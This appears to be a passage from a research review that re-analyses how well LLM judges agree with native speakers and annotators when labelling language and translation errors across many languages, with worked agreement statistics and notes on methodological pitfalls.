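Lavie and colleagues stress the wide gap between people and machines. The second annotator averaged 47.5% over 14 language pairs, while the best entry averaged 13.5% over all 16. But a few languages with very poor translations raise the human average considerably. Many translations into Egyptian Arabic were in the wrong dialect, and many into Maasai were entirely wrong. Annotators often marked the whole segment as an error, so their agreement was high (78% for Arabic and 93% for Maasai).

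For Japanese and Chinese, the two annotators hardly agreed on where the errors were, and AIP came close to matching that low level of agreement. The 2024 translators had also marked the fewest segments in these two languages. Together, these results suggest that when a translation is good, the few errors people mark depend heavily on who is reading. A judge's low agreement with one Japanese translator is therefore weak evidence against the judge. The evidence is much stronger in Ukrainian, where the second annotator scored four times as high as AIP.

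### Translated test questions in nine languages

Researchers often test models in other languages by machine-translating English test questions. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) had people and models mark the errors in DeepL translations of such questions. The languages were Danish, Estonian, French, German, Hungarian, Italian, Lithuanian, Romanian and Slovenian, with 25 items each. Only one professional translator or linguist annotated each language, so the models' agreement with the annotators can't be compared with agreement between humans. Like the previous study, the paper gives the annotators' professions but not their native languages.

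In this study, a model's span matched a human one if the overlap covered at least 80% of the shorter span. GPT-5.2 did far better than the other models:

| Annotator | Spans per item | Recall of human spans | Span F1 | F1 for items with any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 6.05 | | | |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.21 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 6.95 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large | 2.74 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.88 |
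| GPT-4o-mini | 1.40 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| Llama 4 | 1.29 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.63 |

All four LLMs marked fewer spans than the human annotators did, the reverse of what Kasner and colleagues found. This is partly because the models drew longer spans. GPT-5.2's were about twice as long as the human ones and covered nearly as much text in total. The annotators may also have been more thorough than WMT's, because they had to correct each translation and confirm that they had marked all the important errors. The recall and F1 figures imply that roughly three-quarters of GPT-5.2's spans matched a human one, so its main fault was missing errors rather than marking false ones.

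The last column is the closest to a sentence label, and 0.95 looks excellent. But the items average nearly ten sentences. If one sentence in five had an error, and errors fell at random, 89% of ten-sentence items would contain at least one. Flagging every item then gives a high F1. If p is the share of items with a human-marked error, a judge that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, so

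F1 = 2p / (1 + p).

An annotator that flagged every item would get an F1 score of 0.95 if people marked errors in 90% of the items, and 0.82 if they marked errors in 70%. GPT-5.2 probably wasn't just flagging everything, because it found errors in only about 63% of a larger sample of the same kind of translations. The 0.88 scores of Mistral Large and xCOMET are less trustworthy. The five automatic annotators agreed on which items contained errors hardly more often than they would by chance (Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.04).

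Agreement also varied by language. GPT-5.2's span F1 was 0.78 in Slovenian and 0.34 in French, but each language had one annotator and 25 items, so the difference may reflect the annotator as much as the language.

The annotators separated meaning errors from language errors. They labeled each span as a problem of accuracy, such as a mistranslation or an omission, or of fluency and style, such as grammar, spelling or awkward phrasing. However, Thellmann and colleagues report agreement only for the two types combined, and many of their examples would not count as language errors. In a Romanian math problem, "a pound of almonds" became "un kilogram de migdale". This changes the answer, but the Romanian is correct, so a judge asked about grammar should not mark it. A French translation changed the years 600 to 1450 C.E. to years before the common era, also in correct French.

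A second test in the same paper does have separate results for meaning errors and language errors. Thellmann and colleagues took known errors from an existing collection and transferred each into a human translation. This gave them 1,155 meaning errors in 20 languages and 252 language errors in German. All 252 language errors were wrong pronouns, as in the constructed example "Der Tisch ist alt. Es wackelt" ("The table is old. It wobbles"), where "es" should be "er" because "Tisch" is masculine. The span a model marked had to contain the whole error and could include up to three extra words or word pieces on either side.

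| Model | F1, meaning errors | F1, German pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Llama 4 | 0.31 | 0.41 |

Two of the three models did better on the pronouns, so these results give no sign that language errors are harder to find. But the comparison is rough because it compares one kind of error in German with many kinds in 20 languages. Every text also contained an error, so the test can't measure how often the models would flag a correct text.

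### Pali passages labeled by one author

Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, used labels for whole passages rather than error spans, so his results convert directly to the four-cell table. Three LLMs translated passages of Buddhist scripture into English from Pali, an ancient Indian language. A panel of three other models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, labeled each translation by majority vote as valid or as containing a minor or major error. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, labeled 500 of the translations himself. He and the panel could see a published English translation of each passage.

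His totals are enough to fill in the cells, with minor and major errors combined:

| | Metzger: error | Metzger: valid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Panel flags** | 185 | 102 | 287 |
| **Panel does not flag** | 5 | 208 | 213 |
| **Total** | 190 | 310 | 500 |

The panel found 97.4% of the errors that Metzger marked, and he confirmed 64.5% of its flags. Specificity was 67%, raw agreement was 79% and kappa was 0.59. Metzger reports a kappa of 0.559 for the three labels. The three models had kappas between 0.525 and 0.569 on their own, so voting made little difference.

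Nearly all the flags Metzger rejected were for minor errors. He judged 96 of the panel's 170 minor errors to be valid translations, but only six of its 117 major ones. He considers the line between a minor error and a legitimate variation partly a matter of judgment. All the human labels are his, so another Pali scholar might have agreed with the panel at a different rate.

The recall of 97.4% shouldn't be expected on ordinary text, because Metzger deliberately included many likely errors and difficult cases in the sample. He chose 180 of the 500 passages partly because the panel had already flagged them. As a result, the panel had flagged 57% of the sample, compared with an estimated 12.2% of all 46,479 translations. Sampling by the panel's own labels inflates recall because it leaves out most of the unflagged passages, where any errors the panel missed would be.

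Recall and specificity can be roughly corrected by assuming that Metzger would confirm 64.5% of the panel's flags in the full collection, as in the sample, and would find errors in 2.3% of the passages the panel passed (5 of 213). Out of every 1,000 translations, the panel would then flag 122, of which 79 would contain real errors, and miss another 21 with errors among the remaining 878. Recall would fall from 97% to 79%, and specificity would rise from 67% to 95% because most of the unflagged passages are valid. These estimates are loose because Metzger also picked difficult passages within each group, but they show how much the choice of sample can change both figures.

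The study also provides little evidence about language errors. Metzger counts changed meanings, missing content, reversed negations and mishandled religious terms as major errors, and any local problem worth correcting as a minor error. A translation in flawless English could have all these kinds of errors, and the labels don't show whether any of the 190 errors was a mistake in the English.

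## Text written by models in smaller languages

Native-speaker annotators are hard to find for smaller languages, so researchers who build models for these languages have good reason to use an LLM judge, but they have little evidence of how well it works. No published study of a Nordic, Baltic or Celtic language seems to compare native speakers' correct/incorrect labels on generated sentences with an LLM judge's labels on the same sentences. This report therefore has no counts of how often speakers and judges agree in these languages, and no list of constructions on which they disagree. The studies that do involve native speakers ask them to rate whole texts or to choose between two texts.

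### Judges in place of native speakers

Some researchers use an LLM judge in place of human readers. *TF3-RO-50M* (2026) describes small models that write short moral tales in Romanian. Gemini 2.5 Flash went through the tales line by line, scoring their fluency and listing grammatical errors with corrections, which is close to labeling the sentences that contain errors. A rule-based grammar checker provided a second check. The researchers sensibly use Gemini's scores to compare their own models, not as absolute measures of quality.

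*On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* used Mistral Medium 3 to score continuations of 200 short stories on the four-level Finnish scale described earlier. The models that wrote them had only 1.4 billion parameters, but their continuations of Finnish stories averaged 3.81 to 3.83 out of 4. The top score is for grammatically perfect text that reads as if a Finn had written it. Every other score is at least one point lower, so the judge must have given at least 80% of these continuations the top score. Without ratings from Finnish speakers, we can't tell whether the continuations were that good or the judge was too lenient.

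Researchers who study very small languages may not speak them. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) used an LLM judge on texts in several languages, including Upper Sorbian, a Slavic language of eastern Germany. None of the authors who labeled texts for tuning the judge's prompt spoke Upper Sorbian, but they were native or near-native speakers of Czech and Slovak, which are similar enough to let them check facts. Checking grammar is harder, because a Czech speaker may mistake a correct Upper Sorbian ending for an error or accept a Czech ending that is wrong in Upper Sorbian.

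Existing collections of labeled sentences don't show how well judges find errors in model-written text either. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) examined the tests that developers use for Icelandic. One of them, ScaLA, starts from sentences that its developers assume are correct and creates incorrect ones by deleting a word or swapping two neighboring words. Some of the altered sentences are still grammatical. Another test, based on a collection of Icelandic errors, includes sentences with errors among those labeled correct. A judge that labeled these sentences correctly would lose points. Both tests also use sentences written by people, so they don't show which errors models make.

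### Estonian dialogues that sound translated

*Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (Chung and Freienthal, 2026) studied customer-support dialogues written by six models. Three native speakers of Estonian each rated 100 Estonian dialogues as coherent or not and scored their fluency, defined as grammatical naturalness, from 0 to 3. Kappa was 0.385 for coherence and 0.321 for fluency.

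The annotators found most of the dialogues logical but unnatural. They complained of an overly formal tone and of expressions that seemed to come from English. One annotator compared the writing to that of a "B2 level speaker, not a native" (B2 is upper-intermediate). The average fluency score was still 2.11 out of 3, so most of the texts were not broken. The annotators had to decide how much a slightly foreign phrase matters, which may be why they agreed so little.

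Chung and Freienthal had GPT-5 mini score dialogues for grammar, readability, coherence and fluency, and they report that its scores diverged from the native speakers'. However, they compared average scores, which can't show whether the judge and the speakers marked down the same dialogues, let alone the same sentences. The judge's average fluency score ranged from 1.04 for dialogues by Command-R to 2.35 for those by GPT-4.1 mini. Even low agreement on individual dialogues would be weak evidence against the judge, because the speakers agreed little with one another.

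### Compressed scores in Bashkir

Human disagreement is less of a problem in the Bashkir study, *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language*. Three native speakers scored 100 texts by six models from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence and correctness of language. They agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.772 for grammar and 0.770 for correctness of language. Three open LLM judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored texts on the same criteria.

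The rank correlation between the judges' and speakers' scores was 0.462 for grammar, 0.334 for coherence and 0.162 for language. The speakers agreed with each other about equally well on grammar and language, so noisy human scores can't explain why the judges did so much worse on language.

| Model | Grammar, judges | Grammar, speakers | Language, judges | Language, speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
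| YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B | 2.89 | 2.94 | 2.56 | 3.82 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.83 | 2.12 | 2.58 | 3.24 |
| Phi-3-mini | 2.75 | 1.81 | 2.36 | 3.04 |
| DistilGPT2 | 2.35 | 1.48 | 2.56 | 2.39 |
| GPT-2 base | 2.37 | 1.39 | 2.66 | 2.33 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.13 | 1.16 | 2.16 | 1.70 |

The judges used a narrower range of scores than the speakers did. Over all three criteria, the judges' averages for the models ran from 1.89 to 2.89, while the speakers' ran from 1.16 to 3.82. The narrower range alone wouldn't affect a ranking, but it would matter to anyone who turned the scores into labels with a fixed cutoff. On the language criterion, the judges also put GPT-2 base slightly above YandexGPT, whereas the speakers put it 1.5 points below. The judges' preference was tiny, so their more serious failure was missing the large difference the speakers found.

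The correlation for grammar looks better, but it may be a poor measure of how well the judges detect individual errors. The judges gave the three larger models clearly higher grammar scores than the three small GPT-2 models, which wrote 69 of the 100 texts. A judge that could only tell these two groups apart would still get a moderate correlation, even if it couldn't tell which of YandexGPT's texts contained a wrong ending. Calculating the correlation separately for each model's texts would test this, although with 9 to 23 texts per model the results would be very uncertain.

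The texts also differed from what a good model writes today. By the study's measure, only 27% of GPT-2 medium's output was in Bashkir, compared with about 60% for the three larger models. The speakers' language scores may therefore partly reflect how much of a text was in Bashkir. Larger judges might do better than the three tested, but the study gives no evidence either way.

### Fluent and broken answers in Igbo

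The highest agreement comes from Igbo, a language of southeastern Nigeria. Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, had models answer 59 questions about Igbo culture in two to four sentences. Each question came in three forms: entirely in English, in Igbo with English instructions, and entirely in Igbo. A linguist who is a native speaker scored the language of each answer as follows:

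- 2: fluent and grammatically correct
- 1: understandable despite noticeable errors
- 0: largely unintelligible, in the wrong language, or blank

Gemini 2.0 Flash scored answers from seven models, and 1,238 of these answers also had a human score. The two scores were identical for 90.9% of them, and weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalizes larger differences more, was 0.833. Uzor and colleagues conclude that automated judges can reliably assess fluency.

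About a third of the answers the judge scored, 413, were English answers to English questions. These don't test the judge's Igbo, but they don't explain the high kappa either. The linguist and the judge gave different scores to about 113 answers. Even if all of these were among the 825 answers to Igbo questions, the two would still have given identical scores to 86% of that group. By a rough calculation from the published averages, kappa would stay at about 0.8. Nearly all the English answers got the top score, so removing them leaves a more even mix of high and low scores, which raises kappa.

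Broken answers probably explain much more of the agreement between the linguist and the judge. When LLaMA 3 8B Lite got Igbo questions with English instructions, the linguist gave all 59 answers a zero. When the instructions were also in Igbo, at least 55 of 59 got a zero. LLaMA 3.1 8B did nearly as badly in the all-Igbo condition. One 167-word answer consisted almost entirely of the word "agha". A judge doesn't need to know Igbo grammar to give that a zero, and the scoring rules required a zero for every blank answer. At the other extreme, the linguist and the judge both gave full marks to all 177 of GPT-4o mini's answers.

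A score of 1 is this study's closest equivalent to a label for text with a language error, and the linguist seldom gave it to most of the models. For four of the seven, the published averages imply that at most 27 of 708 answers received it. The kappa of 0.833 is therefore good evidence that the judge can distinguish fluent text from gibberish, but not that it can find a wrong verb form in an otherwise good sentence. The judge was somewhat lenient even with the gibberish, giving the two weakest models averages of 0.91 and 1.01, compared with 0.69 and 0.80 from the linguist. Uzor and colleagues don't report a kappa without the broken answers, which would show how much those answers contributed to the agreement.

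Only one person annotated the answers, so the judge's agreement with a human also can't be compared with agreement between humans. Uzor and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to have two people score 100 to 200 answers.

Their results for a different criterion show that a high correlation doesn't guarantee agreement on labels. The judge's scores for how well an answer suited the situation had a rank correlation of 0.883 with the linguist's, almost the same as for language. But the scores were identical for only 22.1% of answers, because the judge's were 0.79 points higher on average.

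### Choosing between Nordic texts

Choosing the better of two texts avoids having to set a cutoff. In the study by Samuel and colleagues, five Norwegian speakers read pairs of responses and chose the more fluent one or called them equally fluent. The 300 pairs came from three models' responses to 100 prompts. Each speaker judged every pair, which took 15 to 20 hours, or three to four minutes a pair.

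The most relevant comparison here is between two versions of one Norwegian model, one trained on its own Norwegian responses and the other on machine-translated ones. The speakers preferred the first version 67.5% of the time, counting each tie as half a win, and about a third of the comparisons were ties. Samuel and colleagues attribute most of the difference to occasional traces of translation in the second version's responses. A few awkward phrases could therefore decide a preference between two long texts. The preference doesn't show which sentences had problems, or whether the preferred text also had errors.

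The automatic scorer that matched the speakers' consensus in 85.5% of cases was trained on language learners' sentences paired with their corrections, and on Norwegian sentences paired with versions translated into English and back. These pairs gave it many examples of both grammatical errors and translated phrasing. The 85.5% also excludes ties, where the differences were presumably hardest to see. The result is encouraging for scorers trained this way, but it provides little evidence about how well an LLM would do with only a prompt.

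*Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* used LLM judges to train models in Norwegian. The judges scored whether responses were correct, safe and concise, but did not specifically assess fluency. The trained models wrote fluent Norwegian with each of the eight judges, probably because they learned only from text they had generated themselves. This result is useful for training, but it isn't evidence that the judges could find errors, even though the paper's title could suggest that a judge with poor Norwegian can still assess the language.

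*SAGA* (2026), which presents a training method for Nordic language models, uses both native speakers and prompted LLM judges. Native speakers preferred text from the SAGA model in 80% of Icelandic judgments, 69% of Danish ones and 52% of Norwegian ones, the last showing no clear preference. On the same 25 Icelandic pairs, excluding ties, Claude Fable 5 preferred the SAGA text 83% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 54%. A researcher who used only Gemini as a judge would have concluded that the method didn't help in Icelandic. Claude's overall rate is close to the speakers', but they could still have disagreed on many pairs. With so few pairs, some of the gap between the two LLM judges may also be due to chance.

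The Icelandic ratings show that a score for a whole text can fail to reflect grammatical errors. SAGA corrects agreement errors that a parser, a program that analyzes sentence structure, can detect. In one example, the original model wrote "við vorum að fá okkur kaffi og spjallaði" ("we were getting coffee and chatted"). The last verb is singular but should be the plural "spjölluðum" to agree with "we". Icelandic speakers rated the SAGA texts as more fluent, but rated the texts' grammar only 0.01 higher. Perhaps the speakers treated wrong endings as a fluency problem, or each text had too few of them to affect its rating. Sentence labels would probably have shown the difference.

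### Correct sentences that sound foreign

The Estonian annotators objected to phrasing that seemed translated, and Samuel and colleagues found traces of it when they inspected the Norwegian responses. Such phrasing often breaks no grammatical rule, like "swim with pleasure" in the earlier English example, so it is a likely source of disagreement between native speakers and an LLM judge. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026) gives the example of "get well soon", which sounds more like a command than a kind wish when translated word for word into Swedish. Swedes usually write "krya på dig" instead. The dataset has one label for direct translations like this and another for words that a native speaker would not have chosen.

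Suppose that, of 100 generated Swedish sentences, five have a grammatical error and another 15 only sound translated. Native speakers who mark everything that sounds wrong will mark 20 sentences. A judge asked about grammar could flag exactly the five with grammatical errors, but its recall against the speakers' marks would be only 0.25. The models in M-GATE missed somewhat more errors than they falsely reported, but Burkert and colleagues excluded style, so that result doesn't show how models handle phrasing that sounds translated.

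Asking the judge about naturalness would make the comparison fairer, but the judge may be worse at assessing it. Kunz (2026), in *Preferences for Idiomatic Language are Acquired Slowly*, trained models on Swedish and tested them at intervals on minimal pairs, some contrasting acceptable with unacceptable sentences and others contrasting idiomatic with unidiomatic phrasing. The models learned to prefer idiomatic Swedish more slowly than correct Swedish, and the preference weakened after training on machine-translated instructions. Many models for smaller languages are trained on such instructions because native speakers have written few.

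If judges have the same weakness, they will catch wrong endings more reliably than translated idioms. The Bashkir judges' results fit this, since they did much better on grammar than on language, but those judges were small and the texts were poor. Kunz measured the models' preferences between sentences rather than their verdicts, and Song and colleagues found that in English, preferences and verdicts are often wrong on different sentences. A direct test would measure a judge's recall separately for grammatical errors and unidiomatic phrasing, both labelled by native speakers.

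### The same verdict in every language

Researchers can also test a judge without native speakers by giving it the same content in several languages and checking whether its verdict stays the same. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, did this with five models, five tasks and 25 languages. They treated each language as a separate annotator and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two annotators. The abstract gives an average of about 0.3, but the averages over all models and tasks in the results are lower, at 0.24 for yes/no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5. GPT-4o, the most consistent model, averaged 0.34 on yes/no verdicts.

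These figures measure consistency, not agreement with people. A judge that answered "correct" to everything would be perfectly consistent but would never catch an error. The judges also decided whether an answer, summary or translation was right, not whether it contained language errors. Every item was a reference answer from an existing dataset, so the expected verdict was always "correct". Kappa can then be very low even if verdicts rarely differ between languages, as with the vets who passed nearly every dog. The last column below gives the share of matching verdicts between languages, calculated from the other two columns.

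| Judge and task | Verdicts of "correct" | Fleiss' kappa | Implied raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, question answering | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 0.54 | 79% |

GPT-3.5 was much more consistent than GPT-4o in these two cases, although its kappa was far lower. An average kappa of 0.3 is therefore poor evidence for Fu and Liu's conclusion that LLMs are unreliable judges across languages. Their conclusion may still be right, particularly for languages with little training data, where they found the least consistency.

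Fu and Liu's figure isn't comparable to the Estonian annotators' kappas that Chung and Freienthal set beside it. The kappas measure whether three people agreed about the same dialogues, while Fu and Liu's figure measures whether one model agreed with itself across translations. A good judge of language errors shouldn't have this consistency. If the Finnish version of a sentence has a wrong case ending and the English version has no error, the judge should give them different verdicts.

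Chung and Freienthal tested consistency by comparing how GPT-5 mini ranked the six models in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian. The rankings for grammar, readability and fluency were similar in all three languages, and they conclude that researchers can use these scores across languages "with confidence". But similar rankings don't justify that conclusion, because the same models may write better in all three languages, and a judge that missed every translated phrase could still rank them in the same order. Native speakers rated only the Estonian dialogues.

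They also report that the judge's coherence rankings were inconsistent across languages. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, was −0.06 between Estonian and Hungarian and −0.17 between Finnish and Hungarian. But the paper's average coherence scores put the six models in almost the same order in every language. At most two of the 15 pairs of models change order between Hungarian and either of the other languages, which would give a tau of at least 0.73. The reported inconsistency may therefore come from how they calculated tau rather than from the judge.

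## Native speakers checking the errors a judge reports

When an LLM judge flags a sentence that a native speaker marked as correct, the flag counts as a false positive in the four-cell table. But the speaker may have overlooked an error, as WMT's annotators often did. One remedy is to show the speaker the flag and ask again.

Having native speakers recheck the sentences that only the judge flagged can change the results a lot. In the 200-sentence example, the judge flagged six sentences that the speakers had passed. If the speakers recheck those six and decide that four do contain an error, precision rises from 0.625 to 0.875, and kappa from 0.51 to 0.67. The new figures are better if the speakers had overlooked four errors, but not if the judge's explanation persuaded them to see errors that weren't there, and the table doesn't show which happened. Rechecking only these sentences also can't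 lower the judge's scores, since nobody looks again at the sentences that both sides passed.

### How far suggestions sway annotators

In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators labeled transcripts with and without suggestions from an LLM. Their labels were 43.9% similar to the LLM's when they worked alone and 71.5% similar when they saw its suggestions. The study attributes the rise to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen. The experts may have been right to accept some of the suggestions, but once they had seen them, their agreement with the LLM was no longer independent evidence that its labels were correct.

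*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found a similar influence on crowdworkers doing a deliberately ambiguous task, but left open whether specialists would resist it better. The results of *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) are more reassuring. Annotators who saw a model's suggestions were more accurate and agreed with one another more, and the students among them corrected many of the suggestions.

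None of those tasks involved language errors. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) comes closer, because its raters reviewed error spans already marked in translations. They changed their own earlier marks least, other people's marks more, and an automatic system's marks most. So they didn't simply accept the system's marks, although they may have changed them most because those marks were worse. A main benefit of the second review seems to have been finding errors the first annotator had missed.

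Speakers are probably more likely to confirm an error that isn't there when the judge reports awkward phrasing than when it reports a wrong case ending. They will usually recognize a wrong case ending as soon as someone points to it, but many phrases start to sound odd once someone asks what is wrong with them.

### Errors found by people and by models

*JuICE* (2026) used this kind of review on a large scale. The researchers had three LLMs write 1,050 stories, ideas and pieces of advice set in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, in English and in the local languages. They recruited 44 native speakers who had spent at least half their lives in the country concerned. Two speakers independently marked the errors in each answer as cultural or linguistic and explained them. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 did the same. The speakers then checked the error spans marked by each other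 and by these two models.

One cultural error was treating the scent of jasmine as a sign of peace in a story, when many Indonesians associate it with death and spirits. A linguistic one was calling soy milk "kacang kedelai", which is Indonesian for soybeans. The table shows how often speakers confirmed the spans they checked, with both types of error combined.

| Answers | Marked by the other speaker | Marked by Gemini 3 Pro | Marked by GPT-5.1 |
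|---|---|---|---|
| United States, English | 64% | 84% | 86% |
| South Korea, Korean | 79% | 91% | 92% |
| South Korea, English | 82% | 91% | 91% |
| Indonesia, Indonesian | 72% | 88% | 88% |
| Indonesia, English | 76% | 89% | 90% |
| Bangladesh, Bengali | 87% | 91% | 93% |
| Bangladesh, English | 73% | 88% | 87% |

Speakers confirmed the models' spans more often than each other's in every row. They had also missed many errors themselves. In the Bengali answers, Gemini marked 9.5 errors per answer and speakers confirmed about 8.6 of them, while the speakers themselves had marked an average of 2.9 each. Together, the two speakers had marked fewer than six errors per answer, even if they never marked the same one. Gemini must have found errors that neither had marked, unless it often split one of their spans into several.

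The models' higher confirmation rates don't show that they were better annotators. The speakers marked more problems of tone, connotation and cultural fit, on which people are more likely to differ. The models' reports may also have influenced the speakers who checked them. One answer suggested a slogan containing "Childhoods Blossom" for a small American town, and GPT-5.1 objected to the plural. The objection is in the final data, so both American speakers must have accepted it, though few readers would probably have noticed a problem unprompted. The researchers didn't include any deliberately false reports to test how readily speakers would accept them.

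### Language errors in JuICE

*JuICE* doesn't report how often speakers confirmed the language errors that models flagged, but it does report how many confirmed language errors the models found. The researchers tested ten LLM judges, and the best six found between 36% and 72% of the explicit language errors, such as wrong grammar, spelling or vocabulary. These figures include errors that only a model had found at first. When the researchers counted only errors that people had found, of all types, no judge found more than 48%, although explicit language errors were again among the easier ones.

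The language errors were also an unusual selection, because before annotation the researchers had another LLM, gpt-oss-120b, correct the answers' grammar, spelling and punctuation so that such errors wouldn't dominate. Those that remained were ones gpt-oss-120b had missed or introduced, so judges might do better on unedited text. Many remained in Bengali, where 59.9% of the errors people found were explicit language errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro sorted the errors into these finer categories, and matched human sorting about as well as two people matched each other (kappa 0.56 against 0.59).

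The researchers kept a span only if both speakers accepted it. This rule removed between 13% and 36% of the marked spans, depending on the country and language. Some of those spans were presumably marked by mistake. Others may have been real errors that only the more careful reader recognized, or phrasing that sounds wrong in one region and fine in another. If a judge flags any of the removed spans, it counts as a false alarm. Errors that nobody marked in the first round are also missing from the data, so the scoring penalizes a judge for flagging them but not for missing them.

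The scores depend heavily on which errors count. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an F1 of 0.51 on all confirmed errors but only 0.25 on those that people had found themselves. Its recall fell from 0.55 to 0.46, which implies that its precision fell from 0.46 to about 0.17. Well over half of its correct flags were therefore for errors that speakers accepted only after a model had pointed them out. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have benefited from its similarity to Gemini 3 Pro, which supplied many of those errors. But Claude Opus 4.7 supplied none, and its F1 also fell, from 0.44 to 0.25.

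The researchers also gave judges one sentence at a time, along with the full answer, and asked whether that sentence contained an error. This resembles an ordinary check of sentence labels, except that cultural errors count as much as linguistic ones. The published scores imply that 18% of the sentences contained a confirmed error, which is enough to calculate each judge's specificity and the share of sentences it flagged.

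| Judge | Raw agreement | Recall | Specificity | Precision | Sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 16% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85% | 0.39 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85% | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78% | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 19% |
| Judge that never flags | 82% | 0 | 1 | undefined | 0% |

The first three judges had the same raw agreement, only three points above that of a judge that never flags anything, but Gemini found more than twice as many of the incorrect sentences as Claude Opus. Claude Haiku flagged almost exactly the right share of sentences, so it would have given a good estimate of the error rate, even though 60% of its flags were wrong. For explicit language errors alone, the best six judges had a recall of 0.31 to 0.65.

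### Corrections rated separately by people and judges

In *METC*, professional annotators and LLM judges separately rated the error types that software had given to corrections, so the judges' verdicts couldn't sway the annotators. Changing "this cars" to "these cars", for example, fixes an agreement error. They rated each classification as good, acceptable or bad, and the annotators didn't know which program had produced it. The annotators had editing experience and had passed language checks, but the paper doesn't say whether they were native speakers.

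The judges matched the annotators about as often as the annotators matched each other, but the two groups disagreed over which English program was better. Annotators rated 71.1% of the older program's classifications as good, compared with 67.4% for the new one, while both judges put the new one ahead by three to five points. The confidence intervals for the human ratings overlap, so the annotators' order could be due to chance, which makes the disagreement weaker evidence against the judges. In German, the annotators and both judges preferred the older program.

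Within the English and German results, the two judges differed most over a third program's German classifications. GPT-5.4 rated 47.8% of them as good, Gemini 3.5 Flash 70.8%, and people 57.3%. The program had described the correction of "Man" (the pronoun "one") to "Mann" (the noun "man") as a pronoun changed to a noun. This is literally true, but the writer had probably just left out a letter. GPT-5.4 required the classification to name the spelling mistake, while Gemini accepted a description of the change.

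Many items had no usable human rating. The researchers assigned each of 800 English items to two annotators, who marked 309 of the 1,600 assignments (19%) as impossible to annotate. German annotators did so for only 11 of 400. The prompt didn't give the judges this option, so they had to choose a rating every time.

The paper's item counts imply that 75 English items had no usable rating and another 160 had only one. On nearly all of those 160, one annotator could rate the item and the other couldn't. The published agreement of 65.1% between English annotators leaves out these disagreements. Counting them all would lower agreement to roughly 51%, if these items contain as many corrections as the rest.

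### When two LLM judges agree

Some researchers save annotators' time by accepting a verdict whenever two LLM judges agree. Labib, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* for 1,730 GPT-4o corrections of learners' English that differed from the reference answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 judged whether each correction was better than the reference, worse or equally valid. They agreed on 64.3%, and two people decided the rest. The table splits the final results by who decided, using figures calculated from the published percentages.

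| Verdict | Decided by the two judges | Decided by people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's correction is better | 30.9% | 4.7% | 35.6% |
| Reference is better | 19.8% | 6.5% | 26.2% |
| Equally valid | 13.7% | 24.5% | 38.2% |
| All corrections | 64.3% | 35.7% | 100% |

People called the two versions equally valid in 69% of the cases they decided, compared with 21% of the cases the judges decided. This may be because the judges disagreed mainly on close calls, but people might also have called many of the cases the judges decided equal if asked. Labib and colleagues report 82% agreement between the LLMs and human experts but don't explain which corrections this covers. If it applied to the 1,113 verdicts on which both judges agreed, people would have overturned about 200 of them.

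Labib and colleagues reason that requiring two judges to agree reduces the effect of either one's biases. This works only if the judges have different biases, and the paper's own results give reason to doubt that they do. Two of the models it tested for correcting grammar, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, did well and badly on almost the same types of error, with a rank correlation of 0.947. The researchers attribute such similarities to shared designs and training data. However, the correlation concerns types of error rather than individual sentences, and both models had been trained further on the same corrections. In Tang and Qu's study, a majority vote of three judges still missed most of the labels that speakers rejected.

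In a constructed example, two judges label 200 sentences, 20 of which are incorrect. Each judge flags ten of the incorrect sentences and six of the correct ones. People see only the sentences on which the judges differ and always label those correctly, so any mistakes the judges share go uncorrected.

| | Judges make unrelated mistakes | Judges share most mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect sentences flagged by both | 5 | 9 |
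| Incorrect sentences flagged by one | 10 | 2 |
| Incorrect sentences flagged by neither | 5 | 9 |
| Correct sentences flagged by both | 0 | 5 |
| Correct sentences flagged by one | 12 | 2 |
| Correct sentences flagged by neither | 168 | 173 |
| Agreement between the judges | 89% | 98% |
| Sentences that people see | 22 | 4 |
| Wrong labels at the end | 5 | 14 |

The judges that share mistakes produce almost three times as many wrong labels, none of which people see, yet they look better because they agree more often and leave people less to do. A single judge would have produced 16 wrong labels, so adding the second judge and the human review has fixed only two. If a researcher then used the final labels to test either judge, it would seem to be right on 99% of the sentences, when it is actually right on 92%.

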